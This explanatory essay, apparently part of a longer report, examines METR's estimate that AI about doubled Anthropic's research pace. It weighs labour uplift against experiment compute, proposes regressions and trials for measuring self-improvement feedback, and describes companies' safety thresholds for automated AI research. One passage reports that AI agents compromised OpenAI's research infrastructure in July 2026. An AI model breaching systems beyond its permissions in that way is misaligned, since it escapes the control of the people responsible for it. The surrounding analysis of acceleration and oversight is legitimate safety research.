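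The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the later rise only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a worse guide to real capability and justify giving more weight to the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make its later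 pace look more unusual than it was.

The unreleased models helped METR assess whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump due to its size, a possibility that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had also raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation. The internal models released to staff after Mythos Preview do not fit it, because their scores kept rising quickly. Adding them raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

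But there could have been a jump as well as a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) had an AI system redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised the figure to 1.69. These are quick refits of a few points with large error bars, but they show that some of the 1.9 could be a one-time gain spread over the year. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

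Most of the METR team settled on "about twice" after weighing the redacted evidence as well as AECI, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to tasks where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. It is much less certain how far the gains carry over to messier work.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, reasoning partly by elimination. Effective compute can grow faster because training compute grows faster or because algorithms improve faster. METR is confident that training compute growth did not speed up, so algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and training methods, must have improved faster.

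Even this step is a little ambiguous because, as dprkay points out, METR's wording might mean only that training compute was not doubling faster than before, which would not rule out one unusually large model. Faster algorithmic progress could also have come from more researchers, more chips for experiments or a fruitful new method. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation that is redacted in the public version.

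METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Most of the evidence for that change is redacted, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw more than anyone else outside the company, not the result of a calculation that another researcher could repeat.

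Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that Anthropic did not immediately comment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, later agreed with much of the assessment. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine, and he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

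If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still have been 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two, and perhaps by ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

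Researchers improve only part of effective compute, so doubling its overall rate of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double. Redwood Research guesses that algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the growth and training compute supplies one-third, or two units and one unit out of every three. If the total doubles to six while training compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply five, so algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. If the normal split were even, it would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this speedup.

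Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes the speed of research proportional to the square root of labour when experiment compute stays on its old path. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs four to nine times the labour. Redwood Research prefers a labour exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies those exponents to several values of the acceleration caused by AI, using the two-thirds split.

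| Acceleration due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift needed, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 12 | 102 |

In the row for 1.7, which corresponds to METR's own attribution, the central figure is below four, so Cotra's starting point overstates AI's contribution a little. The exponent, which nobody has measured well, matters even more.

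Cotra's last step accounts for fishing out. When algorithms improve faster, researchers use up easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace requires a growing uplift. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

We can test the step with the Jones equation. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and r is 1. After four months at 2.5 times the usual pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, so research effort must be 1.7 times its old trend just to hold the new pace. With a labour exponent of 0.55, that takes 2.7 times as much labour, which raises the required uplift from 5.3 to about 14. If r is 2, the required uplift rises only to about 9. An uplift of ten is therefore reasonable if AI has been driving the faster pace for a few months.

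With r at 1, the same calculation over a full year gives an unreasonable uplift of more than 100, far beyond anything Anthropic's staff report. Either r is well above 1, or AI caused only the later part of the speed-up, or another input helped. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits the second explanation.

Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls from October. Employees, voting with emoji, estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The developers in its first trial had believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, and 12 is close to ten partly because the range of plausible answers was so wide. Employees' own work can also speed up a great deal while the company still has to wait for a training run to finish.

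### Did experiment compute do part of the work?

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 28 November 2026) argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to leave that path, because if AI lets researchers prepare four times as many experiments, the company will want more chips to run them.

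Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's rule of thumb for the pace of research, labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. Under this rule, quadrupling labour makes an additional chip about 2.1 times as useful. If chips cost the same as before, a company that was already spending its money well should keep adding them until it has four times as many. When AI multiplies labour by K, the company multiplies research compute by K too, so progress speeds up by K^0.55 · K^0.45, or K.

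On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports the result as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for everything else.

The objection also weakens Cotra's inference. If algorithms need to improve 2.5 times as fast and compute scales along with labour, the initial uplift only has to be 2.5, not 5.3.

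METR's confidence about training compute does not answer Tadepalli's objection, because training a model and testing ideas for it are different uses of chips. Some of the interviews fit the objection. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said they now lacked only ideas and compute, no longer code. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can buy or reassign as many chips as it needs.

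How much credit moves to compute depends on what those chips cost. If each doubling of research compute makes the next chip more expensive, because Anthropic has to outbid competitors or turn away paying customers, Anthropic will stop buying sooner and less credit will move to compute. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling before AI's share of the combined effect reached 80%. In the same formula, however, a rise of only 15% per doubling would bring AI's share of the whole acceleration to 50%. The finding that AI accounts for less than half is therefore fragile, though the broader claim that compute deserves a large share is sturdier.

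Different exponents could lower AI's estimated share. Under the budget rule described earlier, labour's exponent should match its share of research spending, and Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. Using the 41% reported for OpenAI in 2024, AI would account for only about a third of the acceleration. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move chips between uses. For AI's share of the combined effect to reach 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.

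### Anthropic's spending on compute

The direct test would be a monthly record of how many chips Anthropic used for experiments. Anthropic proposed in September that laboratories report how they allocate compute, but outsiders have no such record going back to 2024, only figures for total spending. Josh You reports for Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate the company would spend nearly $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

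A steady rate of compute growth cannot explain an acceleration, so fourfold growth alone is not strong support for Tadepalli's explanation. Compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the old pace. For Tadepalli's explanation to account for the whole acceleration, research compute had to rise above its old trend by the same factor as labour.

If the factor is 2.5, and research compute used to grow fourfold a year along with total compute, then research compute would have had to grow tenfold in the past year. If the total still grew only fourfold, research's share of it had to rise 2.5-fold, for instance from 20% to 50%. That is possible only if the share began at 40% or less, and it would have had to happen while customers were also demanding far more compute. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised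 revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

The fourfold figure is an average over almost three years, so spending may have grown faster recently. Money was probably not the main constraint, since Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes from Anthropic's building plans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Chips may be harder to get, since Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. A company whose spending grows fourfold is probably taking a larger share of the supply, which tends to make the next chip cost more. On balance, these figures suggest that research compute contributed to the acceleration, but by less than the full adjustment in Tadepalli's model.

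### A rival cause or part of AI's effect?

If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made them more useful, it is not obvious that the chips' effect should be subtracted from AI's contribution. On Tadepalli's charitable reading, METR also credited AI with the effects of this extra compute. The same difficulty arose with the Liberty ships, because the yards added equipment as production grew.

The example with a factor of 2.5 shows why no single percentage is correct.

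| | Research compute on old trend | Research compute 2.5 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| No labour uplift from AI | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Labour uplift of 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Starting from an algorithmic progress speed of 2.5, taking away AI but keeping the extra chips would remove about two-thirds of the gain, while taking away the extra chips but keeping AI would remove more than half. These shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more valuable. If Anthropic would never have bought the extra chips without AI, taking away AI would remove the whole gain.

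METR's broad attribution is useful for judging what difference AI has made to Anthropic. The narrower attribution is better for studying the research loop, because the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds staff and chips fixed. If compute stays on its old trend, the uplift in the table makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, not twice as fast. Chips bought with AI's help are part of the slower loop that runs through revenue and hardware. The distinction also affects policy, since Tadepalli argues that a large role for research compute would strengthen the case for restricting it.

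Any acceleration from chips that Anthropic would have bought anyway, because revenue was growing or investors were optimistic, is not due to AI. Timing could help to identify these purchases. AI probably prompted the purchase if research compute rose only after staff began using a better model, but probably did not if compute rose whenever a new data centre opened, regardless of what the models could do at the time.

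### Naam's sceptical case

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1–0.2 on the scale where 1 is the threshold, well below the 0.56 calculated earlier. Naam thinks laboratories need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace, and that better AI may be one of those resources. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data, but allowed that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

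METR published its assessment six weeks later. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment confirms what people inside the laboratories had been saying, and he sees no clear bottleneck ahead. Some well-informed outsiders had also expected less acceleration, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

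A doubled pace, however, does not contradict Naam's claim about the strength of the loop. The staff polls allow a rough check. Reported uplift rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in October. At 29 AECI points a year, capability rose by about 17 points in those seven months, so uplift doubled roughly every 11 points. If an AECI point is worth the same as an ECI point and r is 1, uplift would need to double every 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself. That gives a strength of about 0.4, between Naam's figure and the earlier one. On these assumptions, even the most dramatic self-reports from Anthropic do not imply that the loop has crossed the threshold, as Cotra's extrapolation needs it to. However, the polls asked different questions and were probably too optimistic, and an r above 2.4 would reverse the conclusion.

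*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside those companies. For the same models at 80% success, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for real work is about 12 minutes, and Google's is about 9. The gap had widened since June.

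These figures seriously weaken forecasts that assume an AI with a long time horizon can run a research project alone. They weaken METR's assessment less, because it limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. An assistant that handles ten-minute jobs can still save a researcher much of the day, so uplift can be large even when horizons at work are short. But if uplift depends on people breaking projects into small pieces, it may stop rising once they have delegated all the pieces they can.

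Naam lists three replies from critics: the ECI may be the wrong basis for comparison, real work includes impossible tasks, and Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The second could matter a good deal when the standard is 80% success. If 15% of requests are impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope used in the earlier time-horizon example, this makes the measured horizon 2.6 times shorter, or about eight times shorter if 19% are impossible. To explain a 33-fold gap, though, almost exactly a fifth of all requests would have to be impossible, which would be quite a coincidence.

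The reply about Anthropic's lead is harder to assess because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the best evidence when the company expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about an explosion than Naam, wants Congress to obtain the full version of METR's assessment.

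## How could an experience-curve test be run on AI laboratories?

METR had to estimate by judgement how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, because nobody can tell from one company's history what would have happened with weaker AI or fewer chips. The study of wartime factories got around a similar problem by comparing products whose output grew at different rates. A test for AI research would compare laboratories, or areas of research within them, whose use of AI grew at different rates.

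Nobody appears to have published such a test. Cunningham and colleagues supply a growth equation and list the data it needs, and Chan and colleagues propose ways to collect some of those data. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue for deliberate experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The regression below combines these proposals with the wartime method. It is an illustration, as are the numbers in any example without a source.

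### The regression

Dividing the Jones equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Taking logarithms then produces an equation that a researcher can fit to many laboratories at once:

log g = λ₁ · log H + λ₂ · log M + λ₃ · log E − β · log A + laboratory effect + time effect + chance

Here g is the growth rate of A at one laboratory over a period such as a quarter. (A researcher could also compare areas of research, such as chip software and model design.)

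| Symbol | Variable | What its coefficient means, with the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| H | Human effort | λ₁: percentage rise in g from 1% more human work |
| M | AI effort | λ₂: percentage rise in g from 1% more AI work |
| E | Experiment compute | λ₃: percentage rise in g from 1% more compute for experiments |
| A | Progress accumulated so far | β: percentage fall in g when A is 1% higher |

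The laboratory effect allows for constant differences in how good the laboratories are. The time effect covers anything that speeds up every laboratory by the same percentage in the same quarter, such as a newly published training method. It replaces the time trend in the wartime study and can change from quarter to quarter. But if every laboratory's AI improved equally on the same day, the time effect would absorb AI's whole contribution and nobody could estimate λ₂.

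The three λs add up to the λ of the Jones equation, so r is their sum divided by β. If the λs are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.25 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. But when staff and chips stay fixed, only AI effort can rise as algorithms improve. If AI effort rises by 1% for each 1% rise in A, the strength of the loop is λ₂/β, or 0.3, which is below the threshold of 1. If AI effort rises by 2%, because better models also do better work, the strength is 0.6. A good estimate of λ₂ therefore matters most.

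Ho and Whitfill show how large the gap between r and the strength of the loop could be. They estimate r at just under 1, using OpenAI's growth in staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. They also estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. If compute stopped growing and more labour could only partly make up for it, they would divide every estimate of r by three, which would lower this one to about 0.3.

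### Measuring progress and effort

An experience curve requires a product that stays the same, but AI models keep changing. Chan and colleagues suggest fixing a benchmark score and recording each year how much less compute each company needs to reach it, both for training and for running models. They rate this as moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether companies have to train extra models.

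Burtsev proposes a broader measure, the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices. This is close to the unit cost in Wright's law, but someone would have to keep re-running the same tasks for years.

Older and newer algorithms are harder to compare when the newer methods need more compute than older laboratories had. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) compares them by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. Without that time, the older algorithms might be scaled up poorly, which would make the newer ones look better than they are.

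A laboratory can measure human effort from payroll records, ideally counting researchers separately from engineers, as Cunningham and colleagues recommend. AI effort is harder to count because an hour of work from a better model is worth more. By the older estimates mentioned earlier, one ECI point is equivalent to 15–30% more AI labour. A laboratory whose model is four points ahead would then get 1.8 to 3.3 times as much AI work from the same chips. That range is wide enough to change λ₂ considerably.

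Spending figures offer a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate growth in real research effort by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in total research spending. If a budget quadruples while input prices fall by 20% on average, real effort has grown fivefold. AI research has no ready-made index of input prices, and the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not.

### Why one laboratory's history is not enough

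*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes three trends that have held for about a decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. When all three grow this steadily, a longer record adds little, for the reason Sahal gave about production and time.

Suppose that a laboratory's human effort doubles every year, its experiment compute triples, its AI effort grows tenfold and its algorithmic efficiency triples. Because g stays constant, the regression reduces to a single condition:

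0.69 · λ₁ + 2.30 · λ₂ + 1.10 · λ₃ = 1.10 · β

(The numbers are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors.) Even if β were known to be 0.5 and λ₁ to be 0.16, the data would fit λ₂ = 0 with λ₃ = 0.40 and λ₂ = 0.19 with λ₃ = 0 equally well. One fit implies that AI contributes nothing to research, and the other implies that experiment compute contributes nothing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers adopted the company's coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI adds that its available compute had also grown significantly, so either change could explain the record.

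### New models, outages and chip shortages

Laboratories could learn more from events that change one input without changing the others. The most obvious example is the arrival of a new model that some teams in a company get before others. Suppose two teams were each improving their part of the training process by 10% a quarter. Team 1 gets the new model in April and improves by 16% over the next quarter, while team 2, which gets it in July, improves by 12%. Team 1's rate rose by six points, but team 2's rose by two without the model, so two points are attributed to other changes at the company and the remaining four to the model. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

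The comparison works only if the two teams would otherwise have progressed alike. Managers may give a new model first to the teams with the most promising projects, so a researcher should check whether those teams were already pulling ahead. Team 2 might also postpone work that it expects the new model to do easily, which would slow the team down and exaggerate the model's benefit. A six-month project can't show the effect of a three-month head start. Because improvements take time to feed back into research, the regression would need to match effort with progress some months later. If the delay were wrong, the researcher would credit one model with gains from its predecessor.

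Differences in how much people choose to use AI are easier to find but harder to interpret. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. If the heavy users also produced more, that might be because of the AI, or because they had more urgent projects and larger compute budgets.

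Interruptions give researchers less choice. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Training compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply, but teams also became less productive because they had to rebuild their ways of working under new security rules, so the episode does not isolate the effect of compute. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the compute OpenAI used on Astra, its newest class of model, went to testing the safety and security changes.

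A second restriction shows how quickly a laboratory can adapt. On 7 August OpenAI limited work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's share of the chips in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2%, which is almost useless for estimating λ₃. The restriction could still help to show what happens to a project when chips move elsewhere, if OpenAI recorded the progress of work on both Astra and the other models.

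Shortages of chips might last longer. If a late power connection delays a data centre by three months, the laboratory has less compute for a reason unrelated to its research. However, a company short of chips can protect its experiments by turning customers away, or cut experiments to keep serving customers. A researcher would therefore need to know how the company divided its compute, not just the size of the shortage.

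American export rules on advanced chips have the advantage of affecting Chinese laboratories far more than American ones. But companies can stockpile chips before a rule takes effect or rent them abroad. A shortage can also push researchers towards methods that save compute. Algorithmic efficiency might then rise faster with fewer chips, and the estimate of λ₃ would be too low even though the laboratory was doing less research overall. Since one rule affects all Chinese laboratories at once, including more of them would add few independent observations.

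### Comparing areas of research

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with research that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, than with designing new architectures. If so, a better model should speed up easily checked research more than architecture design at the same company in the same quarter.

This comparison removes the effect of anything that helps the whole company equally, such as a better computing cluster. Suppose growth rises from 30% to 60% a year in the easily checked area and from 30% to 40% in architecture work. The 20-point difference between the two increases is evidence that AI contributed, but it understates AI's total contribution if AI also produced some of the 10-point increase in architecture work.

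The areas may also run out of ideas at different rates. Growth in chip software could slow as it neared its limit, even while AI was helping it a lot. A company may also move its best people to the areas where AI does well. To account for both, the regression would need a separate β for each area and a record of who worked where. A researcher could check the method by running it on dates when no new model arrived, where it should find no effect.

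### Deliberate experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing statistics. Counts of papers miss ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision. The Jones equation was also written for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It therefore predicts almost instant progress with enough AI researchers, even though experiments take time to run.

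They therefore suggest randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment avoids the main flaw in most natural comparisons, which is that the most promising projects get the most chips. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and separating the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. A laboratory could separate these effects by training an old and a new design on both old and new data.

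Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle everything, because only a few companies have enough compute to test an algorithm at the largest scale, and researchers can still analyze good data with a bad model of how research works.

Their proposal varies compute but not access to AI. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a randomised trial of the benefit from extra AI capability and an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and compute. Combining these would produce four groups of teams, each with either an older or a newer model and either normal or doubled compute. If the newer model raised output by 30% with normal compute and by 60% with doubled compute, a lack of compute must have been limiting the newer model's benefit. If the gain were 30% in both cases, the effects of the model and the compute would multiply.

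The number of teams required could be a serious obstacle. In the earlier calculation, each ECI point added about 9% to research effort but needed to add 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose teams' output varies by about 50% for other reasons. A laboratory would then need the following number of teams to have an 80% chance of telling 9% from 15% at the usual standard of significance.

| Gap between the two models | Teams needed in each of two groups |
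|---|---|
| 1 ECI point | about 1,100 |
| 4 ECI points | about 70 |
| 8 ECI points | about 17 |

A trial with models eight points apart looks practical, but it would measure the average benefit over those eight points and could miss a recent increase. Staff would also have to give up their usual tools, which many developers refused to do in METR's second trial. Chan and colleagues note that human performance is hard to reproduce, so a laboratory should test both models in the same trial rather than compare results from different years.

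Cunningham and colleagues also suggest cheaper substitutes. A laboratory could use AI agents in place of human labour in the experiment, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose the answers are 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8 times as much. The 1.8 from doubling both is more than the 1.44 from multiplying the separate gains, which would mean that each input limits the other. The managers would be guessing about situations they have never seen, but their answers would still provide some information about λ₁ and λ₃ at almost no cost.

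### Experiments so far

No laboratory appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied compute or AI access between its research teams. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside laboratories as future work. Trials that give AI to some people and not others are becoming more common, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that they increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing AI. But they usually measure how well people perform, not how fast a field of research advances.

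Researchers have come closer with AI agents, which can be assigned to any experimental group without objection. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that gives an AI research agent a budget and charges it for generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. An experimenter can change the budget while keeping the rest of the set-up the same, which is necessary for estimating returns to research effort.

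*TasteVal* (2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. One AI system decides what to try and interprets the results, while a coding agent writes and runs the experiments. Each run gets 40 hours on a single chip and 120 hours in total, and the benchmark compares the AI with human experts. Fixing the compute lets the benchmark measure the quality of research decisions, which counts of code and agent hours do not measure.

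*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) found in a controlled study that more AI research capacity improved average results, but it also cost more and the gains plateaued. The paper recommends comparing systems on a fixed total budget that covers both the AI researcher and the experiments. Otherwise, an improvement may only reflect higher spending.

When agents decide how much compute to use, it is hard to tell whether using more improves their results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 312 runs, comparing only runs in which the same agent worked on the same model. Runs that used more compute tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But an agent may continue because its search is going well, so success could lead to more compute use as well as result from it. Among runs that used over three-quarters of their budget, the correlation was 0.12 and statistically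 indistinguishable from zero. The study does not treat this as proof of diminishing returns, because those runs also differed little in how much they used.

All of these studies involve small problems with clear scores. They can show that a measurement method works, but λ₂ and λ₃ could be quite different at a leading laboratory.

### How soon would acceleration show?

A regression needs growth rates, and estimating a change in a growth rate takes time. For example, two capability indices might both start out rising by 20 points a year. If the first keeps that pace while the second's pace grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year, the second will have gained 50 · (e^(0.4t) − 1) points after t years.

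| Time since the start | Gain at a steady pace | Gain at an accelerating pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 20 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| 18 months | 30 | 41.1 | 11.1 |
| 2 years | 40 | 61.3 | 21.3 |

If each measurement is typically off by 2 points, the difference after six months is smaller than the noise. It reaches 4 points, or twice the noise, after about 11 months. The simulations of the ECI method detected a doubling of speed much sooner, but in them the speed doubled all at once instead of over 21 months, as it does here.

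Even 11 months is optimistic, because it assumes that researchers know the original pace exactly. If they estimate it from the same data, the best-fitting straight line will be steeper than the original pace and will mask most of the acceleration. After a year, the line would differ from the accelerating index by less than 1 point at every date. After two years, it would differ by about 4 points at each end and 2 in the middle, which is barely visible with this much noise.

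A strict definition of acceleration would take even longer to meet. The question in METR's forecasting study was about a threefold speed-up, with two years of progress equal to the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If the old pace was 20 points a year and a point always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, the accelerating index would meet this definition about three years and eight months after the start.

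Release dates can also make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. If a laboratory always waits six months before releasing a model, the public sees the right trend six months late. But if it shortens the wait from six months to two over the course of a year, 16 months of progress will appear in 12. At 20 points a year, that adds 6.7 points, more than the 4.6 that the real acceleration adds. Lengthening the wait would hide real progress. Researchers should therefore date each model by when it finished training or when staff could first use it.

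### Spillovers and the number of models

Laboratories learn from one another, so comparing a laboratory with a rival that has weaker AI can understate the effect of AI. Suppose a better internal model speeds up one laboratory's research by 10%, and a rival copies enough of the results to speed up by 4%. The comparison gives an effect of 6 percentage points instead of 10. The regression would assign the shared 4% to the time effect, even though it came from AI and is part of the industry-wide feedback loop.

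The memory-chip study handled spillovers by giving rivals' production its own coefficient. That would be difficult here, because the industry's total progress is the same for every laboratory in a given quarter and the time effect already absorbs it. Researchers would need to compare links between laboratories that differ in strength. For example, they could test whether a laboratory speeds up more after hiring from a rival, or whether open publications spread gains faster than secret work.

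Spillovers from outside the industry cause a different error. Ho and Whitfill think academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies. If companies benefit from academic work that nobody counts, measured effort grows faster than the total effort they benefit from, and the estimate of r is too low. A time effect would remove much of this bias if academic ideas help every laboratory about equally.

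The small number of models is harder to fix. Suppose three laboratories each release a major model every six months. Two years provide 12 observations, but the regression has to estimate 10 parameters (four coefficients, three laboratory effects and three time effects, with one half-year as the baseline). That leaves only two degrees of freedom for judging how well the regression fits. One unusual model, such as the very large Claude Mythos Preview, could change every coefficient.

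Splitting each laboratory's work into eight research areas would raise the number of observations to 96. The areas would still receive the same new models on nearly the same dates, so the extra observations would add much less information about AI effort than their number suggests. Small training runs could provide monthly measurements without waiting for a release, but algorithms may improve at a different rate at small scale. Giving teams different models, even for a few months, would create variation in AI effort, which more frequent measurement cannot do.

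## How could these measurements become safety thresholds?

The experiments that would measure feedback properly could take a year or more, and companies may have to decide sooner whether their research is speeding up dangerously. Several have therefore set thresholds in advance, promising to take extra precautions if progress reaches a certain speed or AI can do a certain amount of the research. While its estimates are still uncertain, a company has to act as if it either has or has not crossed the threshold.

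### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which can occur without full automation. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to be improving at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than hiring, extra compute or general productivity, and the trend must look likely to lead to even more acceleration.

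Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. The second is the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

Anthropic measures the doubling on a logarithmic scale. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth, or two years of progress in one. If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore probably not be enough, and Anthropic warns against confusing it with doubling the rate of progress.

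In the July version, Anthropic also settled a question that had come up inside the company. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the steady trend might continue. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect self-sustaining acceleration, but a laboratory could come to depend on AI for most of its research without ever crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

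If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Outside review would become compulsory whenever a risk report left out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or if every competitor that does have one can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. It doesn't promise more because it believes that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

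OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates accelerating AI research from automating it.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Baseline | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
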